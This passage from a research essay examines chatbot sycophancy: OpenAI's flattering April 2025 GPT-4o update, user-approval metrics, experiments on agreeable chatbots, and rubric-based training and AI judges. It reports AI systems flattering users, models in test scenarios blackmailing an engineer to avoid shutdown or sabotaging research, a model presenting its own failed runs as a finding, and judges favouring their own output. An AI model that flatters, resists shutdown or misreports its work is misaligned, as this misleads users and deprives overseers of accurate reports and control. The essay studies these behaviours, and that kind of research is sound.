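OpenAI said that it valued candour but used people's approval to decide whether a model was good enough to release, which is the pattern of application capture. A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, described a similar use of return visits, telling the Times that OpenAI pays attention to them because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Using a proxy this way is sensible as long as other evidence can overrule it, but in April the testers' objections did not overrule people's approval.

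The Times also reports some evidence that OpenAI's standards changed over time. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, said that OpenAI's decision to start tracking usage in early 2023 was controversial. Researchers had judged their work by whether it impressed people, and some asked why it would matter if anyone used it. Two years later, OpenAI was using return visits to help decide which model hundreds of millions of people would talk to.

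OpenAI's standard could have shifted without its researchers changing their minds, because different people were applying it. The company hired thousands of people in those years, many from companies that rely heavily on such numbers. Nguyen's definition covers groups as well as individuals, so a shift of this kind might still count as capture of the company.

Commercial pressure could explain the decision to release the update even if OpenAI's standard of quality had not changed. The company needed more users to justify its valuation and attract investment. For years every big upgrade to the chatbot had brought a surge in usage, but Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati report in *How OpenAI’s Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT* that some staff had noticed a worrying change in how users responded to improvements. A manager might release the more popular version while privately agreeing with the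 testers, much as law school deans tried to climb a ranking they disliked.

Lambert rejects the stronger suspicion that OpenAI deliberately made the model flattering to keep people hooked. He says the people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies are not thinking about retention and have more immediate problems, such as deciding which sensitive questions a model should answer. He may be right about them, but Turley, who oversaw the update, came from consumer technology companies and did care about return visits, so the trainers' motives do not settle why the company launched HH.

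The managers may also have misread the evidence. Many measurements were favourable, while a few testers objected but found it hard to say exactly what was wrong. Lambert thinks that AI researchers are especially inclined to trust "the measurable over the gut check", and points out that relying on a feeling seems risky when every score looks good. Someone whose idea of a good answer had not changed could make this mistake, just as people in the fitness tracker trial who saw a false step count drew the wrong conclusion about their health.

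OpenAI's reaction shows fairly convincingly that user approval had not completely replaced the company's own idea of a good model. Within a week it had described the launch as "the wrong call" and cited the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy. If approval had been its only standard, it would have had no reason to criticise HH for being too agreeable.

The reaction is weaker evidence against application capture, because people keep stating the old value even when application capture has occurred. OpenAI also withdrew the update after a public outcry, and Lambert says that a surprising number of respected people in AI believe the outcry was the only reason. If so, the company was still going by approval, but from a louder group of users.

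HH's ratings after its release would help show why OpenAI withdrew it. If users kept clicking thumbs-up and coming back, OpenAI was judging the model by something other than their approval. If the ratings collapsed over the weekend, OpenAI may have relied on user approval both to release HH and to withdraw it. OpenAI says only that it monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback.

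Based on the published evidence, the managers most likely trusted a proxy too much, and they also had commercial reasons to believe it. Application capture describes their decision quite well, but it was not entrenched in the company, because OpenAI could soon explain what the measure had missed. It said that the testers had been "picking up on a blind spot" in its other checks.

### What OpenAI promised

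OpenAI made its first promises on 29 April in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help with people who enjoy flattery at first and later tire of it, but not with people who have come to prefer it, like the user in the two-answer example whose weights drifted, because they would still report being satisfied months later.

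In its report of 2 May, OpenAI went further and said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to doing so based on qualitative judgments, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, pay more attention to hands-on testing, explain each update's known limitations and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. If the blocking rule had been in force in April, managers would have had to consider stopping the release because of the testers' objections.

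There is reasonable evidence that OpenAI now measures sycophancy and has reduced it. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article from October 2026, gives the company's own figures for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent. In early measurements of real use, excessive agreement fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users find the flattery as bad as ever, although the magazine's five informal tests suggested otherwise.

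OpenAI also told the Wall Street Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful. The written rule is still in place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared a revised version of the spec with its predecessor and found the two similar in philosophy and practice.

The promise to block launches is harder to check from outside, because companies rarely announce a version they decided not to release. The launch of GPT-5 is some evidence that OpenAI kept it, since the company described the model as "less effusively agreeable" and released it even though a less flattering model might please users less. Many users did find it cold, and their anger led Altman to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. But according to Schechner and colleagues, executives later overruled employees who wanted to delay the December 2025 release of GPT-5.2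 to improve the model. Nothing in their story suggests that these employees were worried about the model's behaviour, so this does not show that OpenAI broke its promise.

The testers' position in the company also changed in August 2025, when OpenAI moved Model Behavior, a team of about 14 researchers, into the larger Post Training team (TechBriefly, 2025). People who notice flattery can now raise it while the model is still in training. But they report to the head of the group whose work they are judging, which could make it harder to object to a finished model. A similar trade-off came up when OpenAI later moved its safety work into its research organisation. According to The Next Web, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that safety staff would have a say from the start instead of acting as a final checkpoint, while critics thought they would lose some independence.

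### The targets that followed

Usage became a more explicit goal in the months after the rollback. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the goals in an accompanying memo included a 5 percent increase in daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also missed its target of one billion weekly users by then, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

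In December, Altman told employees that the company's top priority was to improve its models through "better use of user signals". For example, he said, "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". Schechner and colleagues report that he thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on such signals and could now enjoy the benefits. One person who had worked on GPT-4o remembered the effect on daily users as a "'wow' bump".

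Altman's memo fits application capture in one respect, because its stated aim was a better model and its example of success was a place on a public ranking. It also fits ordinary competition, because Google's Gemini 3 had just overtaken OpenAI on that ranking, and customers and investors would have noticed whether or not Altman thought the votes measured quality.

OpenAI already had some reason to doubt that frequent use indicates a useful product. In autumn 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often, so this does not show that heavy use harmed them. Either way, a rise in daily users could include more people who were struggling,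 and OpenAI could not use the total to distinguish them from people who came back because the answers were good.

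## How users judge chatbots that agree with them

Chatbot users rarely see a reward score, but they do see the answers that training on it has made more common. The score could therefore change what they consider a good answer only by changing what they are used to. In one proposed loop, users approve of answers that agree with them, and developers train the next model on that approval. Users then get used to the new model's manner and judge later answers by it.

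Experiments show fairly clearly that users approve of chatbots that agree with them, and OpenAI's April 2025 update showed that training on approval can make a chatbot flatter users. There is some evidence that people's expectations change as they use chatbots, but very little that they come to want a good answer to agree with them more.

That last step determines whether the loop continues. Suppose that, on a ten-point scale of agreeableness, users give the highest ratings to answers one point above what they consider normal. If they consider 4 normal and that doesn't change, training moves the chatbot to 5 and it stays there. But if, after a few months, their idea of normal has shifted halfway to what they are getting, it is now 4.5 and the next version moves to 5.5. Each later version is then half a point more agreeable than the one before.

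### Advice about quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them. The Decoder describes one post by someone who left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

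Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or did not. One of these also varied whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how ratings from people who received agreement differed from the ratings of those who did not, in points on a seven-point scale.

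| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, supposed author varied | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
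| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

A warm tone made no significant difference to participants' views of the dispute. Participants who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less, but the reply influenced them just as much. The 2025 preprint of the same title had reported that people rated the agreeable model higher in both an imagined dispute and a live chat.

Participants often called the agreeable models "objective", "fair" or "honest". They apparently still valued objectivity but treated agreement as a sign of it, which resembles application capture. However, they had only one conversation, which is too little time for a chatbot to have changed their standards. People liked flattery long before chatbots existed, and most of us think a friend who takes our side has good judgment. The experiments show what users already approve of, which is where the loop starts.

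### How much agreement do people want?

Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval, so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of hearing that they are wrong. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues added a neutral chatbot, using a second model to remove validating language from its answers. They had 500 people try an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, then pick one to continue with. People picked the agreeable one 54.6 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

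Chatbots that agree more with users do not always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four versions of one OpenAI model by changing only its instructions. They told one version to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the default version no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 82 percent of the time, the default version 60 percent and the strongly sycophantic version 9 percent.

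Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. On five-point scales, the accurate version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default. The default already agreed with users' stated views in more than 70 percent of test questions, so it may have been about as agreeable as people wanted.

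The experiment could not separate agreement from tone. Participants also rated the accurate version as less respectful, even though it was instructed to be respectful, so a more tactful version might have lost less approval. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* found a similar distinction in its 2026 tests of a new questionnaire, where people trusted a chatbot less when it seemed obsequious and more when it seemed excited.

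People may also want less agreement when they have a problem to solve. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices working on a machine-learning task gave a less sycophantic chatbot higher ratings for offering alternative ideas and for helping them improve. But one participant with a mistaken theory ignored that chatbot's correction and then rated it unreliable because it had disagreed. A developer who trained a model on that rating would teach it not to correct the mistake.

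Some users notice flattery and dislike it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern about flattery in about 9 percent of the online discussions it examined, although other users defended it as a kind of therapy. Noticing flattery may not be enough to protect users from its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), researchers showed some of their 2,800 participants a warning above a chatbot that took their side in a dispute. The warning changed what participants thought of the chatbot, but not how much the chatbot affected their opinion of the dispute.

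### After weeks of agreement

If familiarity changes people's standards, the change should appear in studies that last longer than one conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Most of them had 12 conversations about personal matters with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest used no chatbot. By the end, people with the agreeable chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask their friends and family. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral chatbot, averaging 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale.

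Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot leads people to expect more from human relationships. Their other data partly supports this. The two groups spent about as much time with other people and felt about as well understood by them, so the less satisfied group may have been judging similar company by a higher standard. But the difference was small, satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the researchers did not ask participants what they wanted from a friend before or after the trial.

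The trial offers less support for the idea that people increasingly approve of a manner they know well. Over the weeks, participants felt increasingly understood by both chatbots, though the feeling grew more slowly with the neutral one than with the agreeable one. Their other ratings of the conversations stayed flat or fell slightly. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that people's liking for a chatbot that sought a relationship with them faded during a month-long trial.

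People whose enthusiasm fades may have tired of the chatbot's warmth and want less of it, in which case training on their approval would eventually make the model cooler. Or they may have come to see that much warmth as normal and need more to be pleased, as in the ten-point example. Training would then make the model warmer. Ratings of a single chatbot cannot show which explanation is right. Researchers would have to offer the same people warmer and cooler answers and see which they chose.

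Using a chatbot can also change whom people turn to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. The researchers acknowledge that the effect may not last, since they asked immediately after the conversation. Someone might choose the AI again because the first conversation went better than expected, without changing their mind about what makes a good listener.

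People can also correct their approval of an answer after using it. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asked people to rate a chatbot's answer immediately and again after they seemed to have acted on it, for example by booking a trip. When people changed their trust ratings, they mostly lowered them, often because they had checked the answer elsewhere. Only eight people took part, and they gave second ratings for 71 conversations, so this is an early sign at best. These users had learned more about the answers, and nothing suggests that they had changed their standards for judging them.

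Users' judgments also depend on how the question is worded. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), when people were asked for their immediate preference, they favoured a model's original answers to personal questions over those of a retrained version. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose the retrained version more often, though not significantly more than half the time. A thumbs-up button does not prompt users to consider self-discovery, so a developer who relies on it may miss a standard that users still hold.

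### What users said they lost with GPT-4o

The best-known case of users growing used to a chatbot over a long period is GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI removed it on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it for paying users within days after protests under the hashtag #keep4o. In late September, the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during emotional conversations, whichever model the user had chosen. It announced GPT-4o's retirement on 29 January 2026, withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and did not restore it despite further protests.

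Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 13 percent described dependence on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27 percent described an emotional attachment. One person who had used the model as a creative partner in a business lost access to it without notice. Others had named their chatbots, and one of them wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Many objected to the way OpenAI had made the change, including one user who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

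For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. About 22,900 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it, and Wu counted up to two reasons per post.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Conversational style and quality of answers | 31% |
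| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11% |

These figures describe the protesters, not ChatGPT's users in general. The posts Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts and Lai's from only 381, and everyone in both samples had used the campaign's hashtag. Wu also used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to categorize the posts.

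Many of the reasons do not depend on a change of standard. A person who has spent a year learning how to get good drafts from one model loses some of the benefit of that work when the model disappears. Someone who objects to losing a paid service without notice has a complaint about fairness, which would stand even if GPT-5 were better in every way. The user who mourned Rui may not have been applying a standard at all, since people who lose a friend do not usually want a replacement, even one with the same or better qualities.

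The complaints about style are more relevant to the loop. Protesters called GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI had deliberately made it less effusive. They may have come to expect warmth after long use of GPT-4o, or they may have always wanted it and stayed with GPT-4o because it provided it. They may also have misjudged what had changed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested users' claim that GPT-4o's successors had lost empathy and concluded that they had not. Coldness was also not the only complaint, since some of the Japanese and English comments in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) criticised GPT-5's reasoning and uneven performance.

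Nobody recorded what these users wanted from a chatbot before they used GPT-4o. Researchers could still show unlabelled answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 to long-term GPT-4o users and to people who had used neither model. If both groups found GPT-5 equally cold, familiarity with GPT-4o would be a poor explanation for the complaints. If only the long-term users found it cold, familiarity might be the cause, although they may also have chosen GPT-4o for its warmth.

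### Voters who became harder to please

The best evidence that users' standards change comes from Chatbot Arena. Unlike the 2025 records, an earlier public log identifies voters by a code based on their network address. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses that log to study 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It includes only votes between models whose versions had not changed, so any trend would have to come from the voters, their questions or the website.

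For the same pair of models, the share of votes that marked both answers as bad rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that appeared often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall. When Chen and colleagues compared each voter's votes with that voter's earlier ones, the rise was 1.90 points a month. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher, even on their first recorded vote.

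The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat at about two thirds in 2024. Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model in which a voter sees two answers of quality *q*<sub>a</sub> and *q*<sub>b</sub> and has a threshold *r* for what is acceptable. The voter marks both as bad if the better one falls below *r*, and otherwise picks the better one. Suppose the answers have qualities of 0.6 and 0.5. A voter with a threshold of 0.4 picks the first, and a voter with a threshold of 0.7 rejects both, although the two voters agree about which is better.

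Better models probably raised the threshold, but the data in the log are not enough to prove it. The models on the site improved almost in step with the calendar, so anything else that grew over the same months could be responsible. For example, voters might have started to read more closely and notice more errors, or to ask harder questions. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites laboratory evidence that people change their prompts as they learn how a model responds. Chen and colleagues found a rise of 1.30 points a month even for easy English questions, but the log includes labels for the questions and not their text, so some differences in difficulty may remain.

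Voters can also raise their pass mark without changing what they mean by quality. If the loop holds, users will put more weight on agreement, and voters will start to favour the more agreeable model in a pair. The overall share stayed flat, which gives no sign of this, but gains for some agreeable models could have offset losses for others. The higher pass mark is reassuring in one respect, because these voters were not learning to put up with answers they had once rejected.

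### Standards for writing and art

For creative work, the available evidence mostly compares different people, not the same people before and after exposure to AI. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared passages by people and by AI models. When the models had only a prompt with examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages, while the other readers preferred the AI passages for quality. Training may have taught the first group to notice things that the second group missed, or people with unusual taste may be more likely to study writing. We can't tell from either explanation how a year of reading chatbot prose would affect either group.

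In *Confrontation or Acceptance* (2024), most of the novice visual artists interviewed thought AI images would lower the public's taste but that their own standards would remain fairly high. Several worried about children, who may see few handmade images before their taste forms. The artists have a stake in the matter, and their predictions are suspiciously flattering to themselves. The point about children is still a good one, because they would have no earlier standard to compare with the new one.

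The evidence from the dietitians, who started writing criteria about layout after reading chatbots' answers, is closer to a before-and-after comparison. But they changed their criteria in a single sitting, with the answers in front of them. For the loop to occur, the change would have to last, and people would have to apply their new criteria to answers they have never seen.

### Testing the missing step

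An experiment could directly test whether using an agreeable chatbot changes what people mean by a good answer. Researchers would first ask participants to write down what makes a good answer to several kinds of request, such as advice about a quarrel or comments on a short story. Participants would also compare pairs of unlabelled answers, one more accurate and the other more agreeable. The researchers would then randomly assign participants to use an agreeable, neutral or candid chatbot, or no chatbot, for several months. Afterwards, everyone would judge new pairs, written by people and by models that no participant had used.

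The pairs could be designed to reveal how much weight each participant gives to accuracy. Suppose independent judges have scored the answers, and that one answer leads by *a* on accuracy while the other leads by *b* on agreeableness. A participant who gives accuracy a weight of *w* and agreeableness the remaining 1 − *w* will prefer the accurate answer if

*w* > *b*/(*a* + *b*)

The participant needs a weight above 0.6 to choose the accurate answer if the leads are 0.4 and 0.6, but only above 0.4 if they are 0.6 and 0.4. Someone who chose the accurate answer in both pairs at the start, but only in the second pair after several months, would have moved from a weight above 0.6 to one between 0.4 and 0.6. Real choices are noisy, so the researchers would need to use many pairs and compare whole groups.

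Participants should also say whether each answer is acceptable. If the group with the agreeable chatbot accepted fewer answers but kept choosing the same kinds, only how good an answer had to be to be acceptable would have changed. If the group chose agreeable answers more often than the other groups, its standard would have changed in the way the loop requires. If it chose them less often, people would have tired of agreement.

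As a second check, people who had not used the chatbots could judge the fresh answers by the criteria each participant wrote at the start. If a participant still endorsed those criteria but made choices that increasingly departed from them, that would fit the description of application capture. A participant who now rejected the criteria could explain why, and might have a good reason. For instance, someone who had asked for blunt comments on a story might have found over several months that encouragement led to better second drafts.

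Chen and colleagues propose a similar experiment, in which people use stronger or weaker AI, judge the same saved answers and return for a delayed follow-up. The follow-up matters because a preference that disappears after a few weeks without the chatbot may only have been a habit. Much of the rest of the design has already proved practical. Ibrahim and colleagues kept about 84 percent of their chatbot users through all 12 conversations. To test the missing step, they would mainly have needed to add blind comparisons at the beginning and end.

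## Written principles and rubrics in place of a single score

Developers can write down their standards, whereas GPT-4o's users left no record of their earlier one. OpenAI's Model Spec contains the rule against flattery that the April 2025 update broke. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models states how Claude should act and why. The 2026 version explains the reasons at length and relies more on judgment than on fixed rules. A rubric is narrower and lists criteria for a good answer to a particular request. An AI judge usually checks whether each answer meets them.

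People can read and dispute all of these texts, which they can't do with a reward model trained on raters' choices. But training still requires a way to choose which answers to make more likely, and developers usually do this by turning the words back into a number.

### How the words enter training

OpenAI uses the Model Spec to guide the people who write and judge training data. It also trains some models on the text of its safety rules, using a method it introduced in 2024 called deliberative alignment. A model first answers prompts that include the relevant rules. A judge model that can see the same rules scores the answers. The first model then trains on the best answers with the rules removed from the prompts, so that it learns to follow the rules without being shown them.

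Anthropic has used its constitution as a guide for rewriting answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training conversations in which users ask for advice on difficult ethical problems. The researchers split the constitution into sections and had Claude invent a situation and draft a reply for each. Claude then reread the conversation alongside that section and rewrote the reply to fit the section better. The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well.

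Rubrics lead more directly to a score. HealthBench, an OpenAI test of medical advice, pairs each of 5,000 conversations with criteria written by clinicians. Developers can test a finished model with a rubric like this, or use the total score as the reward in training. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets, and a judge marks two answers as follows.

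| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 4 | Met | Not met |
| Asks which tablets the person takes | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests checking with a pharmacist | 2 | Met | Met |
| Uses plain language | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Both answers score 6/10, so training on the total rewards them equally, even though B leaves out the warning.

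The list is still useful because a pharmacist who reads it can object that the warning should count for more. If the developer raises the warning's weight from 4 to 8, A scores 10/14, or 0.71, and B scores 6/14, or 0.43. With a reward model, the pharmacist would have no line to object to, and the developer would have to collect new comparisons and hope that the scores moved the right way.

Any quality missing from the list still counts for nothing in the total. A model could also earn the three points for asking about tablets by ending every answer with a routine question, whether or not it used the reply.

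### Do AI judges apply the criteria?

Changing a criterion helps only if the judge takes it into account. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this on HealthBench conversations, with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as the judge.

One experiment kept the criterion fixed and changed the answer. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one answer meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it, and the judge marked each separately. The table compares the judge's verdicts on 493 pairs with the results expected from tossing a coin for each answer.

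| Verdicts on the two answers | The AI judge | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 37.7% | 25% |
| Both wrong | 17.8% | 25% |
| Both answers marked as meeting the criterion | 21.7% | 25% |
| Both answers marked as failing it | 22.7% | 25% |

The judge did only slightly better than chance, passing about 59 percent of the answers written to meet the criterion and 40 percent of those written to violate it. Some of the errors may have come from Mistral, since a small model can fail to write the answer it was asked for, although the researchers looked through the pairs by hand.

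In the other experiment, Bagaria and colleagues kept the answer fixed and had Mistral reverse the meaning of the criterion. They expected the verdict to reverse every time, but it reversed for only 16.8 percent of 1,000 answers written by Google's Gemma and 32.2 percent of those written by Meta's Llama.

These figures look worse than the first experiment's, but they are harder to interpret. In 82 percent of the Gemma pairs and 65 percent of the Llama pairs, the judge marked both versions of the criterion as unmet. This isn't necessarily a mistake. An answer that mentions no drug dose, for example, meets neither the criterion "gives the correct dose" nor its reversal, "gives a wrong dose." The judge may also have tended to mark criteria as unmet, and the totals don't distinguish between the two explanations.

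Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the wording of the criteria alone. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to "met" and "unmet" verdicts, was between 80 and 88 percent, against 50 percent for guessing. This suggests that wording influences the judge, but the classifier could also be detecting which criteria are harder to meet. For example, a doctor who knew that chatbots rarely give exact doses could predict many verdicts without reading the answers.

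All the models in the study were small and well behind the best available in 2026, so its error rates are weak evidence about the judges that leading companies use. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better in Gehrmann's test of summaries, though they shared many of their errors. A developer can run the first experiment on any judge quite cheaply, and would be wise to do so before training on its totals.

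### Judges that prefer their own work

A capable AI judge can still favour answers like its own. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and judges the results by the standard it applies to employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met that standard on any task, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A company that used such a model to judge the model's successor would reward the same faults that the judge misses in its own work.

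More advanced models may not be fairer graders of their own answers. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which the more advanced models were no less biased towards their own answers and were sometimes more so. The bias can arise simply because another copy of a model would probably give the same answer to a subjective question, and so will mark that answer as right.

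The size of the bias seems to vary with the task. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), models trained to have different characters scored the same stories and favoured their own character or model family only slightly. But a judge's character did affect the scores it gave, so two judges given the same written standard may apply it differently.

Epoch's staff used rubrics to describe the work of AI models but still decided for themselves whether they could use it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of tests in which the two best models met 65 percent of the rubric items on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not put the models 65 percent of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easier items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that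 22 percent of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

### Teaching reasons or training for the test

A written standard can also give reasons, which a score leaves out. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether reasons matter when training a model. In their fictional test scenarios, an AI could pursue its goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of these scenarios on average. The researchers then trained it on different sets of examples.

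| Added training examples | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| The AI behaves well in situations like the tests | 15% |
| The same kind of situation, with replies that reason about ethics | About 3% |
| A larger set of these reasoned replies | About 1% |
| The AI advises users on their ethical problems, guided by the constitution | About 1% |

The plain examples helped only slightly, even though every one showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the test. The advice conversations helped as much as the reasoned replies and used about one twenty-eighth as much text, although in them the user faced the dilemma and the AI had nothing to gain. Most of the improvement came from the rewriting step, and without it the model misbehaved in 19 percent of the tests.

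Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting training examples by their scores from the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF, but this worked even worse than using the plain examples. They think the scores were a poor measure of proper behaviour in such situations. The model was trained on people's comparisons of ordinary chatbot answers, which presumably contained little information about blackmail, whereas the constitution contains principles that also apply to it.

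Training a model for a test can also make the test less useful. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly on situations like these, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the newer training. This is another case of Goodhart's law, and the researchers noticed it because they had kept other tests out of the training. The experimental model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit of its behaviour.

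The comparison doesn't cleanly separate reasons from cases. The reasoned replies in the third and fourth rows were still about cases like the test, so reasons seem to help whether or not the examples resemble the test. Anthropic's own staff ran the experiments, mostly on two models, and tested conduct that almost everyone condemns. For a question such as how blunt to be about someone's short story, researchers would first have to agree on what counts as misbehaviour.

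Written principles also do not remove the need for a good reward. Kutasov and colleagues do not think their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged this, and they list keeping rewards consistent with the constitution as an unsolved problem.

### Can a written standard capture people?

Nguyen's definition of value capture does not require a number, because a rubric or a page of principles is also an explicit, simplified expression of a value. A rater who spends a year checking medical answers against a rubric could start to think of good advice as advice that meets its criteria.

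A general principle offers some protection because people have to interpret it. To apply a rule that an assistant should help users and not flatter them, a rater must use their own judgment about what counts as flattery in a particular conversation. A rubric item that can be marked as met or unmet requires less judgment, so it is easier to use for training, but also easier for people to adopt without applying their own judgment. Similarly, the hide, a measure of land based on what would support a household, took more judgment to apply than the acre, a measure of area.

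A careful text may do little to stop people from chasing a number that comes with it. Governments chased their rank on the Human Development Index despite the report and warning published alongside it. A company with a thoughtful constitution and a weekly compliance score could end up chasing the score in much the same way. OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 despite its written rule against flattery.

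But the rule did help people see the mistake afterwards. A written rule stays the same while its readers' tastes change, so it can reveal drift that a fresh survey of those readers would miss. It can also preserve an old error, much like the reward lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe, so developers need to revise it. A revision may correct such an error or quietly lower the standard to fit what models already do. If developers publish both versions with their reasons, outsiders can at least argue about which happened.

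Users could absorb a written standard without reading it. Millions of people talk to models trained on these documents and may come to expect the kind of tact or caution that a few authors chose. No published study seems to have checked whether this happens, or whether raters' idea of a good answer changes after months of working from a rubric. Kutasov and colleagues measured changes in models, and Bagaria and colleagues measured a judge's errors, so neither study shows whether people's standards changed.

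### Separate scores, separate models and human readers

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue that evaluators should report a model's capability, the robustness of its behaviour and its developer's openness separately instead of combining them into one safety score. This would stop a strength in one area from hiding a weakness in another. Their main illustration is an audit of ten models based on public documents. They call the audit exploratory, and it did not test whether readers make better decisions with separate scores.

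Epoch's results give a practical reason to keep more than one score. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on its benchmark index, yet Hong found a 17-point gap between them on Epoch's own work. But separate scores can still be unreliable. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 popular benchmarks in which the best models scored close together on 29. They also cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16 percent of which used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

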